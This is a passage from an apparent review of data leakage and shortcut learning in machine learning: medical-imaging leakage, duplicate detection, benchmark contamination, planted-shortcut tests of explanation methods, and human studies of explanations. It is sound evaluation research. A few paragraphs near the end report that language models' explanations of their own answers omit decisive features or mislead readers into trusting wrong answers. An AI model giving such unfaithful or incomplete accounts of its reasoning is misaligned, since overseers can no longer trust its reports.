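In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) checked 44 studies for three safeguards: splitting by person, testing on an independent dataset, and controlling for differences such as age, sex and scanner. Only two studies had all three. The mean reported accuracy was 78.5% in the 27 studies with a low risk of leakage, 91.3% in the 11 with unclear methods, and 97.1% in the six at high risk.

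These studies differ in many other ways, so leakage need not explain the whole gap. Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period included only three studies.

Splitting by slice does not explain every implausible result either. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate a study that reported nearly perfect accuracy. The team got much closer to the original results when they split by slice, but their accuracy on one task was still only 79.55%, compared with 99.99% in the original study.

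### Copied images and shared patients

Images of the same patient can leak information between training and test sets even if they are not duplicates. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, estimated leakage from duplicates and from shared patients in a popular collection of 7,200 brain-tumour images. Its curator had announced that the current version contained no duplicates and no overlap between training and test images.

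Duong and colleagues found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images, or 79%, had a copy among the training images. Many copies were mirrored or rotated, so an earlier search had missed them. They also identified many patients by matching images to one of the original collections. Of the 917 test images from that collection, 915 came from patients who also appeared in the training images.

They then trained the same models on two kinds of split. The first kept together only the copies that the earlier search had found, while the second kept together all known copies and all images of a known patient. Accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points, from the first split to the second:

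| Test images | Pretrained network kept fixed, new final layers | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Had a copy in training under the first split | 3.9 to 9.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| Shared only a patient | 2.3 to 6.9 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| No known link | −5.5 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 1.2 |

For the fine-tuned networks, having scans from the same patient in both the training and test sets distorted the results about as much as having copies of the same scan in both. The two effects partly overlap, because a copy of a scan also comes from the same patient. The figures also exclude any effect of the more obvious copies, which the first split had already dealt with.

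Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, deliberately put such copies back. In training sets of about 3,000 images, they replaced more than 1,100 with near-duplicates of test images, keeping the mix of tumour types and viewing angles the same. Accuracy rose from 96.5% to 99.1%.

The results in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict those of Duong and colleagues. In what appears to be the same release of the collection, Vangala, Guda and colleagues found near-copies of 460 test images in the training set. Removing those 460 test images left average performance essentially unchanged, and they concluded that the networks were not relying on memorised images.

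But their search did not look for mirrored or rotated copies. If the 1,269 test images that Duong and colleagues identified include these 460, then about 809 (71%) of the remaining 1,140 "clean" images also had a copy in training, and the comparison was mostly between leaked images and other leaked images. Duong and colleagues had made a similar mistake. They first estimated the effect of leakage at less than half a point, but withdrew the estimate because the search was incomplete and the leaked and clean images also differed in source.

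How much leakage inflates a score also depends on how a network was trained. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) photographed 172 pieces or piles of rubbish many times each. Networks trained from scratch scored 15 to 19 points higher when photographs of the same item could appear in both the training and test sets. The difference was only 1 to 2 points for three networks first trained on a large general image collection. These networks already scored about 98% or more on new items, which left little room for leakage to raise their scores. Jahan and colleagues also reviewed 30 published waste studies, of which 20 had split their data by image and nine did not describe their split.

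### Where attributions help

Attributions are most useful for finding illegitimate inputs, particularly when each input is a named column in a table. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes a model that classified children's respiratory diseases from hospital records. One field had an unusually high SHAP score, and the researchers removed it after finding that it contained phrases such as "wheeze present". They warn that SHAP cannot rule out other leaks.

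Sometimes a simpler check is enough to find leakage. In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, feature selection and explanations highlighted eight variables that could not be known before diagnosis. One was called "is_dead", which anyone who read the column names with the prediction date in mind would have removed. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends excluding in advance any input that would not exist at the time of screening, such as the findings of a later colonoscopy. Attributions are more useful for fields whose contents reveal the outcome even though their names look harmless, like the one with the wheeze.

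Heatmaps are much less useful when the fault is in the data split, because a network that recognises patients may still highlight the brain. Vangala and colleagues compared heatmaps for their leaked and clean images and found almost no difference, with 29.1% of the attribution falling outside the brain for leaked images and 28.1% for clean ones. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because many of the clean images probably had copies too.

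Heatmaps do sometimes show that something is wrong. Heatmaps for the waste networks trained from scratch often covered the background. *More slices, less truth* reports that heatmaps for the worst errors of networks trained on heart scans highlighted the structures around the heart instead of the heart. Either finding is a good reason to investigate, but a shortcut could produce the same heatmaps without any leakage.

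The tumour collection also contained a shortcut. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished images with tumours from those without with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 95.9%, because the two kinds of image came largely from different sources. The networks did not receive these properties as input, but the pictures themselves can carry traces of their source.

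Duong and colleagues covered the tumours and found that one set of models still identified the tumour type 83.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% with the tumours visible. The covering still revealed each tumour's size and position, but the models made little use of its appearance. Neither check needed an explanation method.

### Checking the split and the preprocessing

Keeping each patient on one side of the split is easy when the data include identifiers. *MalariaNet* describes a standard set of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patient slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, but researchers have usually split the set by cell. The right unit to split by is sometimes less obvious. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out that a patient's two eyes share features such as blood vessel patterns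 and are usually photographed with the same camera, so both eyes belong on the same side.

Searching for near-duplicate images is a poor substitute for checking patient identifiers. When Huang and colleagues tried their search on a dataset with known patients, it found only 5.8% of the pairs of slices from the same person. A looser search finds more pairs but raises more false alarms. A standard image-matching method at a common setting flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray dataset where Vangala and colleagues' stricter comparison found no duplicates. The method compares coarse outlines, which are very similar in X-rays of different chests. It therefore helps to test any search on data known to be free of duplicates before trusting its count, and to include mirrored and rotated versions of the images in the search.

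Data with hospital markers should be split by site instead, and a model meant to predict the future should be tested on later data. In *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026) recommend splitting data by laboratory, date and protein family. They describe a program that predicted functions well for proteins similar to its training examples but poorly for dissimilar ones from the same families.

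Researchers can check for leaks in preprocessing by redoing every step with the training data alone. These leaks can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy, even when the inputs are pure noise. Suppose a study has 100 patients and 10,000 random measurements of each. By luck, the best measurement will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the diagnosis. If the researchers select it using all 100 patients, including the 30 in the test set, it will seem to predict the test patients' diagnoses too. The correlation should vanish in those 30 if the researchers select the measurement using only the other 70.

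Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure at once. A model that still does well with random labels must be exploiting a leak. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* reports that AUC fell to 0.548 when the researchers shuffled patients' outcomes, and cites this as evidence against systematic leakage.

That conclusion is too strong, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between an illegitimate input and the outcome. A model that predicts sepsis from a prescription for antibiotics would also fall to chance. How the labels are shuffled matters too. Yagis and colleagues gave all of a person's slices the same random label, so a model could get the right answer by recognising the person. With a new random label for every slice, accuracy would have been about 50% and the leak would have stayed hidden. To catch leaks in preprocessing,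 researchers also have to shuffle the labels before they fill in missing values or select inputs.

### Whether training-point rankings expose duplicates

A training-point ranking looks like a natural way to find copies, but the influence formula that Koh and Liang use has a catch. If a training image is an exact copy of the test image with the same label, both have the same gradient $g$, and the score is

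$$I = -g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

When $H$ has only positive eigenvalues, no gradient of the same length as the copy's (measured using $H^{-1}$) can give a stronger helpful influence. A longer gradient can, and gradients are longest for examples that the network fits badly. A network that has memorised the copy fits it almost perfectly, so the copy's gradient is short.

Suppose the copy's gradient has length 0.1 and points in the same direction as the test image's gradient, while an unusual training image has a gradient of length 2 whose cosine with the test image's gradient is only 0.3. Their influences are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.6, so the unusual image ranks above the copy. Dividing each score by the length of the training example's gradient puts exact copies at the top. Mirrored copies may still rank lower, unless the network treats mirror images alike.

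Comparing images directly is a simpler way to find exact copies and needs no trained network. Rankings could be more useful for finding shared patients, where image comparison does badly. The scans with random labels would make a good test, because only other slices of the same person can help the network label a test slice. A ranking that works should put those slices first.

### Test questions in the training text of language models

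Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many test questions are also available. A model trained on a question and its answer may get it right by recall. Outsiders usually cannot search the training text for these duplicates. Those who can often look for long runs of words that also occur in a test question, but this method misses questions that someone has reworded or translated.

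Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that does not require the training text. The order of the questions in a published test is often arbitrary, so a model that never encountered the file should not find that order especially probable. A researcher calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, and does the same for $m$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, then

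$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If the model gives the published order of the questions a higher probability than each of 999 random orders, $p$ is 0.001. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss questions that appeared in the training text individually or in another order.

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. A drop suggests recall, though the new questions may be harder. Comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions from the old test has the same weakness as the first estimate from Duong and colleagues, because the two groups may differ in difficulty and the "clean" group may contain copies that the search missed.

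A model's activations could help reveal leakage if they differ between text from its training data and other text. To train a detector for this difference, a researcher needs examples of both. Text that is certain to be absent from the training data was often written after training ended, so the detector may learn to recognise recent topics instead. Even a reliable detector would show only that a question was in the training data. To find out whether the model's answer depends on having been trained on the question, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it, or suppress the activations that seem to encode the memorised content, and check whether the answer changes.

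## Explanation methods tested on planted shortcuts

Researchers measure how often explanations miss a shortcut by deliberately training networks to rely on one. They add a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that it relies on the mark. They then train a second network on unmarked images and check whether an explanation method can distinguish the two networks.

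### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into five stages of development, grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, or recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a shortcut in the images of a single class, either a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, only the "pre-puberty" class had the tag.

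To confirm that a network relies on a mark, they use a "spurious score". They take unmarked images that the network does not assign to the marked class $j$, add the mark, and count how many switch to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{mark}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If 90 of 100 images switch, the score is 0.9. A network counts as faulty if it scores above 0.85, and as clean if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three marks. A network that scores 0.5 counts as neither.

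The score is a good test for a shortcut in its own right, and it needs no explanation method. But someone has to know which mark to add, and the experiment asks whether explanations can do without that knowledge. It uses three measures, each of which compares two sets of explanations:

| Measure | What it compares | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The faulty network's heatmaps of marked images, and ideal heatmaps that highlight only the mark | Low similarity |
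| Cause for concern | The faulty and the clean network's heatmaps of unmarked images | High similarity |
| False alarm | The clean and the faulty network's heatmaps of marked images | High similarity |

For heatmaps, similarity is a standard index of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network). These are the results for the hand X-rays:

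| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

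When the tag is in the picture, the heatmaps highlight it fairly well. With the blur they do badly even for someone who knows what to look for. (An appendix table that seems to report the same comparison gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The false alarms are more troubling. Adebayo and colleagues also compared a clean network's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal heatmaps for a faulty network. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the faulty network's own heatmaps, so the clean network appeared more faulty on this measure. One possible reason is that some heatmaps trace a tag's sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned. The similarity index may also be partly to blame, since two mostly black pictures resemble each other.

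Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images would not alert anyone to the tag. Their scores support this less clearly than their text suggests. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on cause for concern, which is weak similarity by the paper's own guide, so the heatmaps of the two networks did differ. Two clean networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much, which would make the difference useless as a warning, but the tables don't include that comparison.

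The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that someone who doesn't know about the mark only looks at images without it. This assumption is often false for natural shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag by looking at heatmaps of horse pictures that had it. The measure therefore covers only cases where someone neither knows about the shortcut nor sees images that contain it.

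### Concept vectors and training-point rankings

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and Adebayo and colleagues built a concept vector for each. They added vectors for the planted marks, then tested whether concept scores differed between faulty and clean networks. When the planted marks were among the concepts tested, the scores differed for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. With only the clinical concepts, the test found no difference for any mark. This negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would be, because a test on a handful of concepts can easily miss a real difference. Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps, though.

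Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point rankings also worked only with the right input. Given a tagged test image, the faulty network's ranking had more tagged training images near the top. But a common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test image's class, and this share went up in the faulty networks. Someone who relied on it would have trusted the faulty network more. (The rankings came from a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network, with a correlation of 0.87 between their outputs, so they are a step removed from the network itself.)

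### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged networks that recognise dog breeds, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each for deployment. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other in the dark. These are the median ratings:

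| Explanation | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about possible shortcuts and given concept scores rejected the faulty network. Those who were warned but given no explanation preferred it to the clean one.

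Among people who had not been told what to look for, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. This is slightly better than the usual summary, which is that explanations do not work unless people know what to look for. The training-point ranking also lowered the clean network's median, so it may just have made people more sceptical. Heatmaps and concept scores left the clean network at 4. They seem to have given people a vague sense that something was wrong, which was not enough to make them reject the faulty network. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, so a one-point drop is hard to interpret.

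### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it, so they used a classifier instead of people. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier to tell faulty networks from clean ones by single explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks, for new images.

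The idea has a neat basis in information theory. For the best possible classifier, the average loss in bits is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers mostly fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 0.5 for guessing. The ranges below cover three shortcuts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

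| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training-point ranking | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps revealed which networks were faulty at least 98% of the time, even for unmarked images of unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person to the fault.

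They also found that the earlier measures barely distinguish noise from ideal heatmaps. Noise heatmaps scored 0.965 on known-signal detection and 0.996 on cause for concern, while ideal heatmaps, constructed to be exactly right, scored 1.000 and 0.991. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without a noise score on the same measure. The new score separates the two clearly, at 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the ideal.

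The two results are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person who doesn't know the shortcut can find it from explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain any trace of it. The classifier Cardozo and colleagues used was trained on labelled explanations from networks with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was "unknown" only in that nobody pointed to the stripe. An engineer with one network and no suspicions couldn't train such a classifier, and one who could would do better to add the stripe to some images and measure the spurious score.

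A classifier trained on stripes would be much more useful if it could also detect squares. That would suggest that shortcuts leave a common signature. Otherwise, the classifier may be detecting something specific to one kind of contaminated training data.

### Attribution rankings over a whole dataset

A single heatmap shows a person so little that some researchers look for patterns across many. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, OSCAR, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They planted a correlation instead of a mark. For a network that recognises blond hair, they chose 10,000 photographs in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. They similarly linked sex to fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

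OSCAR compares the suspect network with two others. One learns the same task from data balanced by sex, and the other learns to predict sex. The method divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one ranking per network. The main measure is a partial correlation,

$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{suspect}},\, e_{\text{sex}})$$

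where each $e$ is what remains of a network's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced network's ranking predicts. Suppose the suspect and sex networks correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.75 with the balanced network. The partial correlation is then only about 0.09, because almost all of their agreement comes from regions that any network would use, such as the middle of the face.

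The measured correlations were far higher, at 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. They fell when the researchers weakened the shortcut by adding more exceptions, such as blond men. When exceptions made up 40% of the training data, the correlation was negative for faces and close to zero for X-rays. This is good evidence that the measure follows the strength of the shortcut. The significance tests are less convincing because they shuffle regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a smooth heatmap tend to have similar ranks.

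Researchers often check whether sex can be read from a network's activations. For one network design trained on faces, a simple classifier did this with an AUC of 0.982 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.972 when the training data were balanced. Because sex was readable in both cases, this check provides almost no evidence about whether the network relied on it.

OSCAR requires the user to suspect the shortcut. It needs labels for the suspected attribute, enough data for a balanced training set, and images that line up with one another. Someone with all this could also find the shortcut by comparing accuracy by group, which was only 21% in the worst group for one face network. OSCAR adds the location of the cue, even when people can't see it. To test the location, Achara and colleagues turned down the suspect regions inside the network and turned up the regions tied to the task, after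 tuning the amounts on labelled test images from other folds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for that network and from 17% to 38% for another. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other, perhaps because the cues for sex are spread over the whole image.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset mixes shortcuts that affect different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to OSCAR, calculates the correlations for each image and sorts the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns. It covers five datasets, all with planted correlations. One pattern in the face data matched mostly images of blond men, and the network misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of that pattern.

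The patterns help find errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

It is less certain whether the maps show the shortcut itself. If a network relies on the highlighted regions, hiding them should narrow the accuracy gap between its best and worst groups. Hiding the regions highlighted by the group maps narrowed the gap in three of ten combinations of dataset and network and widened it in seven. Hiding parts of an image can disturb a network for other reasons, so the researchers also changed the network's activations, turning them down in the shortcut regions and up in the task regions. This narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, but some of the improvement may have come from turning up the task regions rather than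 from the shortcut maps.

The maps are also easy to misread, because a region can be highlighted when the suspect network and the sex network both give it an unexpectedly *low* rank. The method still handles one known attribute at a time. To find candidate attributes, the researchers suggest first running a program that looks for groups of images with many errors.

### Heatmaps of the training images

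A shortcut that is missing from a test image can't appear in its heatmap, but it is still in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore draw heatmaps on training images. They score the influence of a training image by the cosine between its gradient and the test image's gradient, and then ask which of its pixels that score is most sensitive to:

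$$\text{heatmap} = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}} \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}})\big)$$

The inner gradients are with respect to the weights $\theta$, and the outer gradient is with respect to the pixels. The cosine avoids influence functions' problem with gradient length. Influence functions often gave Bacha and George atypical images.

In one demonstration, a network learned to tell sheep from cows, and the training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner. The network mistook many unmarked sheep for cows. For one of these, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the sheep, which did not explain the error. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

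With this method, the user only needs to notice that the network misclassifies some sheep, without suspecting the square, so it comes closer to finding an unknown shortcut than the other methods do. But the user needs at least a few images on which the shortcut fails, and a random held-out test set may contain none.

The demonstration is one example, and the larger test supports the claim less. Bacha and George marked between 0% and 100% of the dogs in a training set, in 17 steps, and measured how much of the heatmap fell on the mark. This share rose as the networks came to rely on the mark. But the test images were ships to which they had added the same mark, so the user had to know about the mark, unlike in the demonstration.

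A separate check supports the heatmaps in general. Bacha and George kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels ranked highest in the heatmap, trained the network on that image for one more step, and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.08 on average, but it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70% of the pixels.

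### Shortcuts planted in the activations

ShortKit-ML, a toolkit from Cajas and colleagues, checks a network's activations for traces of an attribute such as sex. To test its detectors, they planted shortcuts in randomly generated activations, without training a network, by shifting a few dimensions up for one group and down for the other. At a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of 12 detectors flagged the shortcut, and at shifts of 0.8 or more, 8 did.

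Because some detectors are unreliable, Cajas and colleagues recommend counting a shortcut as found only when at least 7 of the 12 agree. This rule gave no false alarms and caught every shift of 0.5 or more, but missed the shift of 0.2. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm and four never did on these data, so in effect the rule requires at least four of the remaining five to agree.

It also transfers poorly to real data. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, no more than 6 of 13 detectors flagged sex for any network, so a threshold of seven would have missed it. Yet for one of those networks, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex almost perfectly from the activations. The detectors that did not flag sex included two that had caught the planted shifts every time. On photographs of faces, where gender is easier to see, 10 of 13 detectors flagged it. As with OSCAR,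 the user must supply labels for the suspected attribute.

### How far planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

The MIMIC-CXR result gives reason for caution about all these experiments, because planted shortcuts differ from natural ones in ways that affect the scores. Adebayo and colleagues study networks that change their answer more than 85% of the time when the mark appears. Many real networks rely only partly on a shortcut, as the deep network did with the blue strips around aeroplanes, and might well fall between the two thresholds.

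Even when the shortcut is planted, the correct explanation is partly an assumption. The ideal heatmap is assumed to highlight only the tag, but a network that relies on the tag may also use the bones, and a heatmap that correctly showed both would score lower. Natural shortcuts add to this problem because they can overlap with legitimate evidence, as when the breast tissue that indicates a patient's sex lies in front of the lungs.

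Researchers can also plant only the shortcuts they have thought of. Tags and stripes are easy to name and usually stay in one place, so tests that use them make heatmaps look better than they are. The planted correlations in OSCAR are more realistic because the cues are natural and only their frequency is artificial, but researchers still chose the attribute. A method's failure on a simple planted mark is therefore more informative than its success, at least when the mark was in the images that people inspected.

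Experiments with planted shortcuts usually have about as many faulty networks as clean ones. Suppose a method catches 80% of faulty networks and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. With equal numbers of each, 80% of its alarms are correct. If only one network in twenty is faulty, about 17% of its alarms are correct, and an engineer who has investigated several false alarms may stop investigating them.

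## Whether explanations help people find faults

Experiments with people measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. An engineer studying the imaginary network that classifies faces by a watermark may like its heatmaps, be able to predict its outputs, or realise that it relies on the watermark. Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a person who looks only at the mouth can predict most of the network's outputs without ever finding the fault.

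### Who uses explanations

Most users of explanations want them for finding faults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and most of them struggled to work out why their models performed poorly. In the organisations that did use explanations, the engineers who had built the model were usually the ones using them, to debug it. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments the paper lists, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Attributions were by far the most popular kind of explanation, and nobody reported deploying an explanation of a whole model.

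The interviews show what people use, but not whether it works. Organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the correct answer for an explanation, which is a bit worrying. If the expert expects a heatmap to highlight the mouth but the network relies on a watermark, a faithful heatmap will look wrong. This is harmless if the engineer then suspects the network, and Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers did use such mismatches as leads. The danger is that the engineer will instead try other explanation methods until one agrees with the expert.

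*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers examine a model's inner workings to debug it, while clinicians care about whether its outputs are clinically relevant.

### Explanations in words

The newest experiments are mostly on language models, whose explanations are text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct, with either no explanation or one of several kinds. They rated reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, as the least helpful, with 56.5% of responses favourable. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated afterwards and independently of that reasoning, which had the weakest connection to how the model reached its answer.

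People became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. When they found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. Part of this pattern may arise because people who already believe an answer rate any explanation of it as helpful.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning and asked readers whether they noticed a problem. Readers who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to notice, and omissions were the hardest errors to detect. This is a problem for debugging because a written explanation will often omit the shortcut a model used. For example, if a model relies on a watermark but its explanation describes the curve of the mouth, a reader who doesn't know about the watermark will see no mistake.

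*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict what they will do in related cases. It also lists ways these explanations fail, such as leaving out a feature that demonstrably affects the decision. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, then broke this principle in a slightly altered version of the case. Explanations that improve predictions on average can therefore still omit the feature an engineer needs to find.

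The way an explanation is presented also matters. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment in which explanations of a discriminatory model came with one of three levels of persuasive padding. As the title indicates, the padding led to unjustified support for the model.

### Predicting what a network will do

The largest experiment on prediction comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. Each person studied five images together with the network's decisions, then guessed its decisions on seven new images, and did this three times. Some people had heatmaps while studying, but nobody had them during the test, so a heatmap could not simply give away the answer. A control group had maps of what catches the eye in a picture, which contain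 no information about the network. The score for a method is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}$$

There were three tasks. In one, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. In another, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the accuracies after the last round of study:

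| Studied with | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activations of a late layer, had a utility of 1.34 for the wolves. Over all three rounds, three of the six methods tested gave a statistically significant benefit for the wolves, three for the leaves, and none for the foxes.

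The wolf result is some of the best evidence that heatmaps can help people find a shortcut. The network misclassified half of the images, so a person who only recognised the animal would have predicted its decision half the time. To do much better, people had to notice the background. But this design needs many images on which the shortcut fails, and an ordinary test set rarely has them.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence the network, but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether their size, shape or colour matters. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three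 tasks, and many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

The study also compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by deleting the highest-ranked pixels. The most faithful methods were not the most useful, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. With six methods per task, I would put little weight on the negative sign, but the result means that a good deletion score can't replace a test with people.

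### Spotting a wrong prediction

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, used related tasks to find out whether people can tell when a network is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the class the network had chosen and the class that was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds:

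| What people did | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged its prediction correct | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Picked the class it had chosen (chance: 25%) | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Picked the correct class (chance: 25%) | 71.2% | 26.4% |

When the network was wrong, people identified the class it predicted about twice as often as chance, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct class, so predicting a network's output is a different skill from detecting its mistakes.

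The first row shows that people's approval is weak evidence that a network is right. If a network is right 80% of the time, then at these rates it is right in about 81% of the cases that people approve.

People still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how well they understood the explanation method, and the ratings fell after people saw their own scores.

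This study has no group without explanations, because the class names are hidden and such a group could only guess. It also tests whether people can catch individual errors, which is a different task from finding a shortcut.

### Judging whether a network is fit for use

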